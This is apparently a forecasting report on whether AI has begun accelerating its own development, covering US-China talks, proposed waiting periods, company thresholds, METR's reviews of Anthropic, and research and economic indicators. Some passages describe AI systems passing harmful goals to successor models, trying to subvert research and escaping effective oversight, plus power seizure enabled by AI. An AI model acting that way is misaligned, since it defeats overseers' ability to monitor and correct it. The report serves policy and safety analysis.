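After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. A week later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down calls for closer cooperation. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the channel and further cooperation but still opposed any loosening of export controls.

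A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it does not limit what either country builds. A limit would require much more trust or some way to check compliance. The September agreement is therefore good evidence that the two governments will talk during a crisis, but only weak evidence that they would agree to slow down.

*AI 2027* expected governments to act late and mostly in secret, and it underestimated how public the argument over controlling AI would be. In the scenario, the US government becomes deeply involved with the leading company only after China steals a model in February 2027, and Chinese approaches about arms control fail later that year. In reality, by December 2026 the two countries had a channel for incidents, company leaders were publicly asking for legal limits, and an outside group had published an estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing.

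The scenario was closer on how the government would be inclined to act. In May 2027 of the scenario, the US government demands security clearances for staff who work on the leading company's models. In reality, the government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, almost a year earlier, though that order concerned access to finished models rather than work on new ones. The scenario's most dramatic measures, such as plans to seize data centres and attack Chinese ones, come in the summer of 2027. Officials would probably keep such plans secret, so their absence from the public record is weak evidence that nobody has made them.

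### What 22 researchers asked governments to do

Chan and colleagues make the most detailed case for acting before an intelligence explosion begins. The group of 22 includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argue that progress during an explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking, so governments have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives.

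The first of the three main risks they describe is that capabilities could advance faster than society can adapt. The order of advances also matters, because a model that helps people make biological weapons might arrive before the safeguards against misuse. In a smaller example, US agencies and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption at the start of December. Officials can publish a warning in a day, but organisations need longer to act on it because they have to replace their encryption one system at a time. The White House said that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

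Loss of control is the second risk. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. An AI system with harmful goals could pass those goals on to the models it helps build. Companies could use other AI systems to supervise the research, but nobody yet knows how to make that reliable, and recent models are harder to oversee than earlier ones.

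The third risk is to checks on power, which work only while no company, government or official can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the others. A country could turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. Within a country, leaders normally need many soldiers and civil servants to cooperate. If AI did those jobs, a small group could seize power with much less support.

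Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these effects may be milder than they fear. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give people time to respond. Physical experiments and supply chains could slow the use of new inventions, and the spread of AI could preserve a balance of power.

Their proposals fall under three headings:

- Visibility: companies would report standard measures of how much research AI does and how fast models improve, along with incidents involving internal systems. Independent evaluators could test models before companies use them internally.
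- Constraint: governments could make further development depend on adequate safeguards, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They could also develop ways to pause particular work in data centres and to verify international agreements.
- Preparation: governments would write emergency plans, improve defences against misuse, and make sure that their own use of AI stays within the law. Citizens would need access to AI good enough to detect and challenge abuses.

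Visibility is the easiest to justify, because it is useful whether or not an explosion happens. Estimates of the returns to research vary so much partly because outsiders don't know how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Constraints are harder to justify in advance, since a limit that is sensible in an explosion could be wasteful without one. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse the power to impose them by slowing every company except one it favours.

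### What a waiting period would do

Amodei's November essay outlines a US law based on part of this agenda. It calls for risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on the overall pace of frontier AI. His views on legislation have changed quickly. In February, according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he cited the slowness of legislatures as a reason for caution about regulating AI. By June he wanted mandatory testing.

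The speed limit would be a waiting period. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Safety research is exempt. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an expert agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

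The comparison fits because a fixed wait has more effect as research speeds up. The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year if it always used its newest model to build the next one.

| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Anthropic's current 14-day wait would barely slow a company that takes 120 days to build a model. A 90-day wait would slow a company that needs only 30 days to the pace of one that needs 120 days and does not wait. The longer wait could therefore prevent the fastest kind of takeoff, with moderate drawbacks if no such takeoff is coming.

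The idea would work less well if companies made bigger improvements with each generation, or if older models could do most of the research while the new one waited. Someone would also have to decide when a model counts as new, since companies keep improving their models after the main training. None of these problems makes the idea unworkable, but the simple table shows the largest effect it could have.

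### Costs of slowing down, and competition

Critics argue that restrictions would do more harm than good. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut out newcomers. A delay also postpones new medicines and other benefits. Amodei himself calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

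By a rough calculation, the disagreement depends less on the size of AI's benefits than on what competitors do during a pause. Suppose a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 100 years of AI's benefits. A six-week delay loses about 0.12 years of benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.12 percentage points. If a catastrophe would be only as bad as losing ten years of benefits, the delay has to lower the chance by more than about 1.2 points. Someone who thinks a careful developer's pause hands the lead to a careless one may expect the delay to raise the chance of catastrophe, which would make it a mistake on either assumption.

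Amodei says the top US companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. If competitors maintain their pace, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead over another US company, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic may end up with less than a month of lead for safety research. If so, it has already committed more time than it can spare, and future delays would require it to give up its lead.

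The risk of theft makes the problem worse. Christiano wants companies to pause progress on frontier algorithms until their security and safety methods are ready, but he also worries that someone could steal a powerful model or the techniques behind it while its developer waits. Anthropic's use of its delay to improve security is a sensible response, and a delay that left security unchanged would be much harder to defend.

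Anthropic and OpenAI both voluntarily stopped valuable work in 2026 despite competition. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its latest delay, although share prices move for many reasons. But these pauses were short, and each company chose when to end its own. OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow similar standards. Voluntary limits seem more likely to last if companies can verify one another's behaviour, which is one of the main arguments for outside auditors and for law.

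### Who would hold the brakes

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned that AI could go very badly if people lose control of the future to it, or if power ends up with a single person or company, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Measures against the first danger can increase the second. For example, an authority strong enough to stop every dangerous training run could also decide who is allowed to have advanced AI.

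Le Pogam's sharpest criticism of Amodei's plan is that Amodei discusses at length how to make AI trustworthy but never discusses the officials who would control the off switch. Amodei expressed a similar worry in a September interview quoted in Obsolete, where he said that one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company could. He suggested some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments, which he thought would take years to arrange. If AI time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow eightfold in each of those years.

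Obsolete raises the more basic objection that any democratic process should begin with whether to build such systems at all, and that Amodei and others have already made that choice for everyone. Laws on testing and auditing do not answer this objection because they take development for granted. Forecasters should still take its political effect seriously, since voters who feel they were not consulted may support much stricter measures than the companies propose.

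### The dispute over handing authority to AI

In late November, AI executives began arguing publicly about whether people should eventually let AI make society's decisions. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and also cited earlier remarks by Amodei, including one in February that society would want to turn some "life-critical" decisions over to AI.

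Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" and that it was absurd to suggest he did. He said that AI must remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if giving those up would be more efficient. He distinguished between AI that completes a whole task, such as designing a drug, and AI that governs people. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* adds that he does not expect that Claude could safely build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. Axios stood by its report.

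Amodei's distinction is clear for a self-driving car and a parliament, but many cases fall between them. A system that allocates hospital beds completes a task and also exercises authority over patients. A system that decides which AI research to pursue also does both, if its choices determine what the next model will be like.

The other companies' stated positions are close to his. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, also rejected one. In an essay on 30 November, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of using such language for commercial advantage while selling much the same kind of automation.

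No leading developer publicly says that it plans to hand over control. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this makes little difference, because none has a convincing plan for keeping control of superintelligence once it exists. He thinks every alternative to handing over control is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees, and hopes that trustworthy AI can help people monitor and contain other AI systems. But Barak also thinks that companies will lose control on their present path, and that his approach needs a cap on the rate of progress, which he does not know how to set.

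Authority could also shift without anyone planning it. If AI's recommendations are usually right and people have little time to check them, approval becomes a formality. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review of code declined although management had asked only for more output. Records of what people still check would therefore be better evidence of this kind of change than statements of intent. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research wants governments to require reports on how much of the research process companies have automated. These reports would be more informative if they also showed how often people examine an AI system's decisions and how often they overrule them.

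## Telling which stage has been reached

Emergency plans, audits and waiting periods help only if someone can tell when they are needed. Nobody can observe the stage of a transition directly, so people use test scores, working hours, spending and staff opinions to infer how much of its own development AI has taken over.

It is hard to tell which stage has been reached, partly because the change is gradual. By Anthropic's index, the share of its research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and no single day marked a new stage. Measurements also lag, since a benchmark score measures a model whose developers made their main decisions months earlier. Whether a milestone has been reached can be disputed too, because no company is likely to lay off its software engineers just to test whether it has an automated coder. And the companies that hold the best data decide how much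 of it to publish.

### The companies' thresholds for AI research

AI companies have tried to settle some of this in advance by writing capability thresholds into their safety policies. The table compares the thresholds for AI research. OpenAI's wording comes from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

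| Company | Threshold for faster research | Threshold for replacing researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company makes two years' worth of progress in one, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain | A model could stand in for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost |
| OpenAI | High: the model helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024. Critical: a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Critical: the model is a superhuman research scientist |
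| Google DeepMind | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost |

The dates matter because companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Anthropic lists four earlier versions from the same year.

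The thresholds correspond to very different amounts of acceleration. An assistant worth as much as the researcher it helped would double research labour, which by Greenblatt's formula would make progress about 1.5 times as fast if computing power stayed fixed. Most assistants are worth less than the researchers they help, so a company could reach OpenAI's High level with a smaller acceleration. Anthropic's doubling of the rate of progress would take about 3.5 times as much labour, and OpenAI's Critical level about 19 times as much. Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "substantially".

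This helps in interpreting the rating OpenAI gave its newest model. thezvi quotes the system card, in which OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same ratings. The card, published on 17 November, has a section on the tests OpenAI used to assess High self-improvement. It also has sections on tests for the Critical level in biology and cybersecurity, but its table of contents lists no Critical-level section for self-improvement.

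The rating fits the OpenAI survey in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, since High is defined by almost the same comparison. But OpenAI's models have recently improved only about 17% faster than Epoch's estimate for leading models. So a company can have a model at the High level even though its overall progress has sped up only modestly. Anthropic had made a much stronger claim a week earlier, when it announced that it had met its own threshold.

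### METR's objections in May

Anthropic's earlier attempts to show that it was below its threshold had drawn criticism. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. One minor fault was that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it.

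METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

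The review shows that a company can be right about its stage without having demonstrated it. It also reveals a weakness in METR's reasoning, since the absence of public reports becomes less reassuring as companies keep more of their best models to themselves.

### Has Anthropic crossed its line?

By August the dispute had moved from full automation to the pace of progress. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared Anthropic's successive statements, several of which appeared in its share prospectus.

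| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Acceleration is below a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic has already missed an acceleration in this way, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | The models of 15 July may plausibly have crossed the threshold |
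| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models |

The last two statements are compatible, because the system card concerns one model and the amendment concerns the company's research as a whole. METR's reviewers and Ajeya Cotra may also disagree less than they seem to, because they were considering different periods. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. Cotra, who works at METR but was commenting on her colleagues' report as a reader, wrote in November, about data that ran to October, that the threshold "has already been crossed", in a post that thezvi reproduces.

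A more basic difficulty is that the threshold of 2 is much more precise than the measurements. METR objected to "less than a factor of 2" partly because one of Anthropic's own indicators implied 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial when the 95% interval for the rise in benchmark scores runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution around 1.9 gives about a 40% chance that the true multiple is above 2.

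Whether Anthropic has doubled its pace also depends on the baseline. According to Zinner, Anthropic's policy compares its current pace both with the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI and with the pace it would expect now without that help. If METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration is right, then without AI Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate. It would have to reach 2.4 times its old rate to double its pace on both comparisons, and METR's estimate is only about 2. If Anthropic's best earlier period was also 20% faster than the average METR used, METR's estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6 when measured against that period.

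On these figures, Anthropic had probably not met a strict version of its threshold in October. But the policy also applies when the company expects a doubling, so Anthropic could say it had met the threshold without having observed one. This rule makes sense because evidence of faster progress comes from models that already exist, so a company that waits for proof will apply its safeguards too late.

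However, outsiders cannot check the forecast. Zinner points out that the amendment doesn't name the models behind the forecast or give any dates or figures for the acceleration. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them. Companies also have a legal reason to err on the side of listing risks in a prospectus, because shareholders can sue over those they leave out. The determination is therefore good evidence that Anthropic takes a doubling seriously, but weaker evidence of how close one is.

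Crossing the line should change what Anthropic does. Its policy describes plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search those records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. The policy also describes plans for ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether Anthropic's models have harmful goals. When Anthropic announced the determination, it said it was still "evaluating the implications". Rodriguez argues in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that the company should now do what it promised.

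Past practice gives some reason to doubt companies' formal determinations of whether a model has crossed a threshold. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to rewrite or sidestep a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically has not. If he is right, a company's behaviour would be better evidence of what stage it believes it has reached than its formal determinations are. He would still like companies to honour thresholds when they think a crossing should not count, since a commitment adds little if it applies only when the company agrees with it.

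### A single jump or a faster trend

Even with full access to a company's scores, it takes time to tell a permanent change of pace from a single large improvement. Suppose that scores on a capability index have been rising by 15 points a year. In one possible future, a new model brings an immediate jump of 5 points and the old rate then resumes. In another there is no jump, but the rate doubles to 30 points a year. After *t* months, the total gains are

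jump: 5 + 15*t*/12

doubled slope: 30*t*/12

| Months | Old trend | Jump of 5 points | Doubled slope | Doubled slope minus jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 10 |

After four months, the gain is exactly the same in both futures. After a year, the gains differ by 10 points, which is two-thirds of a year's progress at the old rate.

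Errors in the scores make the wait longer. Suppose the company finishes a model every two months, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. A forecaster who picks whichever explanation, a jump or a new slope, better fits all the scores would be wrong about 28% of the time after six months, 15% after eight months and 1% after a year. A real forecaster would do worse, because nobody knows the size of the jump or the new slope in advance, and both changes may have happened at once.

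The philosopher Toby Ord has applied this argument to METR's finding. According to Rodriguez, Ord points out that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. If forecasters allow for a jump, Anthropic's scores have since been rising only about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR got the same figure when it included models from all developers, but for different reasons, so the two results do not confirm each other. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. This is a fair defence of METR's judgment, but it gives outsiders no way to test Ord's explanation.

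Forecasters who treat a jump as a trend can overestimate a model's time horizon. Soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an analysis by Forecasting AI Futures converted the increase in the model's index score into almost three doublings of the time horizon in two months, giving a 50% horizon of 87 hours. METR's November results put even the later GPT-6 Astra at only around 40 hours, so 87 hours was probably much too high.

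A total can also grow at an increasing rate even if each of its parts grows at a steady rate. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Throughout that period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's grew tenfold. The total grew faster because Anthropic's share of it increased.

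For example, suppose one company starts with revenue of $10 billion and triples it every year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate has changed. Similarly, a chart of the best AI model from any company becomes steeper when a developer that has always improved faster takes the lead.

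### Separating speed, cause and feedback

"Has the transition started?" combines three questions. Has progress sped up? Did AI cause it? Will it feed on itself?

Three companies could all be progressing at twice their old rate for different reasons. The first hired more researchers and bought more computing power. The second has its researchers use AI as an assistant, which gives them a large but fixed advantage. At the third, each new model speeds up research by more than the last one did. Their benchmark scores could be identical today. In two years, the first might have run out of money for more staff and chips, the second might still be at twice its old pace, and the third might be far ahead of both.

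Benchmark scores can show how fast AI is improving if they cover enough time and the right kinds of work, but some may be too insensitive to show an acceleration. Rodriguez cites METR's observation that AI's mathematics scores have not begun rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Finding the cause of an acceleration requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI, because timing alone can mislead. Rodriguez finds it suggestive that Anthropic's acceleration seems to begin around October 2025, about when Claude could first write code by itself for hours. But Anthropic said in its August risk report that it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the acceleration in 2025, and that AI had become a key factor in sustaining it afterwards. If so, the start date is a coincidence, and the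 lasting faster pace is better evidence of AI's role.

Records of staff and computing power would help, because they show how much the other inputs grew. An experiment would be better still, in which a company gave its newest internal model to some randomly chosen research teams a month before the others and compared how much they achieved. Teams depend on one another's work, so the result would understate a gain that spreads through the whole company. Even a short delay could also set the company back against its competitors.

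Forecasters will probably answer the question about feedback last. The pace could double and stay at that level even if feedback were too weak to sustain itself. To show that the acceleration is growing, a forecaster has to measure the pace at least three times, and one reliable measurement can take most of a year. If the pace rose from 2 to 2.5 and then 3.2 times the old one while spending grew at its usual rate, the case for self-reinforcing progress would be strong. By then, the company would have been progressing at more than twice its old speed for well over a year.

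Anthropic's threshold combines all three questions because, as Zinner explains, the policy also requires a trend that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The published evidence is strongest for the doubled pace, though the margin of error is wide. The evidence for AI's role relies more on METR's judgment. For the continuing trend, outsiders have little more than METR's finding that there is no obvious obstacle.

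### Indicators inside the research process

Finished models provide evidence late, so researchers have looked for earlier signs in how companies do research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics of how much research AI does, how fast AI improves and how well people oversee the work. The metrics include the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour, how researchers divide their time, how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, what AI systems have permission to do, and how often those systems try to subvert the research.

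Researchers' daily work and the permissions given to AI agents could change well before benchmark scores do. If researchers spend less of their week writing code and more of it checking AI's work, their job has changed even if the next model is not finished. Similarly, a company whose permission list lets agents start large training runs without approval has shown that it trusts them with that decision.

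Other metrics may change late or not at all. A company whose AI could replace most of its researchers might keep hiring anyway, because people are still useful or because it is growing. Capital's share of spending could rise because AI is replacing staff, because chips cost more, or because the company decided to train a larger model. For this reason, Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend using the metrics together. They would be worried, for example, if companies used AI in more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in its work.

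The paper's most original idea is the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight people achieve. Suppose AI agents make 100 changes a day that each need ten minutes of checking, and five people each spend two hours a day checking. The work needs about 17 hours of checking a day and gets ten, which leaves a gap of about seven. If the agents double their output and nothing else changes, the gap more than triples, to about 23 hours.

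Automation could also narrow the oversight gap. AI systems leave detailed logs, constantly monitoring them is more practical and acceptable than constantly monitoring people, and better systems may make fewer mistakes. A company could use the time that AI saves to check more of its work. Measuring automation alone would therefore not show whether the research had become more dangerous, whereas the oversight gap bears directly on that question.

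Companies would have to disclose sensitive information to make these metrics useful. The paper suggests confidential reports to governments, perhaps published as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect commercial secrets, but they could hide the fact that one company was far ahead. Outsiders can estimate headcount and computing power use from public sources. Figures from the companies on these inputs would help settle the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli over how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI.

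### Progress in pretraining

Progress in pretraining could be another early indicator. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its average error, called the loss, falls fairly smoothly as training uses more computing power. Better methods reach the same loss on the same text with less computing power. Developers can measure this efficiency gain in small test runs, months before a full-size model has finished training and been tested on benchmarks.

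A company could publish how long its pretraining efficiency takes to double. If that time fell from 12 months to six, pretraining research would be moving twice as fast. The figure would reveal little about the company's methods, which Anthropic says it wants to protect, though competitors would learn how well the company was doing. METR saw historical data on pretraining efficiency at Anthropic, so an outside evaluator could confirm the figure without publishing the data behind it.

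The indicator leaves out reinforcement learning and the other later stages of training, which have produced much of the recent progress in reasoning and long tasks. A model with a lower loss is usually more capable, but the size of the gain varies from one ability to another. Small test runs can miss improvements that work only at large scale and exaggerate others that stop working at that scale. A shorter doubling time would also not show whether people or AI produced the gains. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central pretraining ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, so pretraining could speed up for reasons that have little to do with automated research.

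### Signs in the wider economy

In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus concluded that information technology was not bringing the world close to an "economic singularity", in which growth would keep accelerating. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Takeoff Tracker* follows 12 US indicators that should eventually change if AI starts to cause explosive growth. Three come from Nordhaus's list of six. The lab left out his other three because they are hard to measure or could move in either direction. For example, the ratio of capital to output might rise while companies build automated factories and fall once the factories are running.

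The tracker grades each indicator by how unusual its latest values are. The lab fits a trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019, then simulates the following years many times, assuming nothing fundamental changes. If the indicator's average over the latest year is higher than at least 95% of the simulations, it counts as strong evidence of a takeoff. Between the 80th and 95th percentiles it counts as mild evidence, between the 20th and 80th as neutral, and at or below the 20th as evidence against.

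In June 2026, two of the indicators gave strong evidence, three gave mild evidence and seven were neutral:

| Grade | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total productivity, labour productivity and energy use; real interest rates; two measures of capital's share of spending through the whole supply chain |

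The lab saw no decisive evidence of takeoff, which seems right. Five of the 12 indicators reached at least the mild category. Each had a 20% chance of doing so even if nothing had changed, so two or three would probably have reached it anyway. Several of the five also measure similar things and tend to move together.

The two strong results are also partly due to how the lab defines normal. Its simulations stay around the trend's level in 2010 instead of continuing to rise, so an indicator that was already rising for other reasons before modern AI can count as strong evidence. The lab chose this deliberately because it also treats a persistent trend as evidence. That is reasonable for tracking automation over decades, but it makes the grades less useful for detecting a sudden change in 2026. The measures of growth and productivity, which would change most directly in an economic takeoff,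 are all neutral.

Most of these indicators would detect a rapid transition late. If an industry that makes up 0.5% of the economy doubled its output in a year, total growth would rise by only half a percentage point, which could easily be mistaken for an ordinary good year. Real interest rates could rise earlier, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer lenders more. But rates also respond to government borrowing and monetary policy, and they would stay flat if investors didn't expect the transition.

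Capital's share of spending through the supply chain would probably be among the last indicators to change. It measures how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to the owners of machines and other capital, rather than to workers, at the producer and all its suppliers. At 100%, machines would be making more machines with no human labour. That would be clear evidence of the self-replicating industry in Forethought's slowest feedback loop, but AI could have transformed research years before then. If a rapid transition stayed inside a few AI companies, or if they stopped it at an early stage, most of the tracker's indicators might never show it.

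| Indicator | When it would probably change | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time and AI's permissions | Early, as people move from doing work to checking it | Whether progress is any faster |
| Pretraining efficiency | Months before a finished model | Gains in later training, and their cause |
| Benchmark scores of internal models | When each model is ready for testing | Work that is hard to score |
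| Benchmark scores of public models | After release, if the company releases the model | Progress that a company keeps to itself |
| Research headcount | Late or never | Automation in a company that keeps hiring |
| Growth and productivity | Late | A transition confined to AI research |

### Calling a stage too soon or too late

How much evidence someone needs depends on what they plan to do with it. If a precaution costs *C* when it turns out to be unnecessary, and going without it costs *L* when it was needed, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of a transition is above

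*C* / (*C* + *L*)

If lacking better records of internal AI use when they are needed would do 99 times as much harm as keeping them unnecessarily, a company should start keeping them once the probability that they are needed reaches 1%. A long halt to training might prevent only three times as much harm as an unnecessary halt would cause, in which case the probability that it is needed would have to reach 25%. Two people who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about whether to act if they weigh these harms differently. A government also doesn't need to be sure which stage has been reached before it takes precautions that would do little harm if they proved unnecessary.

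A warning sign can be worth acting on even if it is usually a false alarm. Suppose a transition has a 10% chance of beginning in a given year, and a warning sign appears in 90% of the years when one begins and 20% of the years when none does. When the sign appears, the chance of a transition is 33%, so two out of three alarms are false. Acting is still right if being without the precaution when a transition begins would do more than twice as much harm as taking it unnecessarily.

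But the formula doesn't account for people who stop listening after repeated false alarms. Announcing a stage too soon could also persuade a competitor that it has fallen behind and needs to take more risks. A company might move its staff onto emergency work before that work is useful, and governments might pass rules for a kind of AI that does not arrive.

Waiting for better evidence also has a downside, which grows with the speed of progress. In the example of a jump and a doubled slope, the forecaster needs eight months of data to cut the error rate to 15%. If the slope has doubled, those eight months bring as much progress as 16 months at the old rate. By then the company may also have used several new models in its own research, including for security work and for checking later models, and some of those decisions would be hard to reverse.
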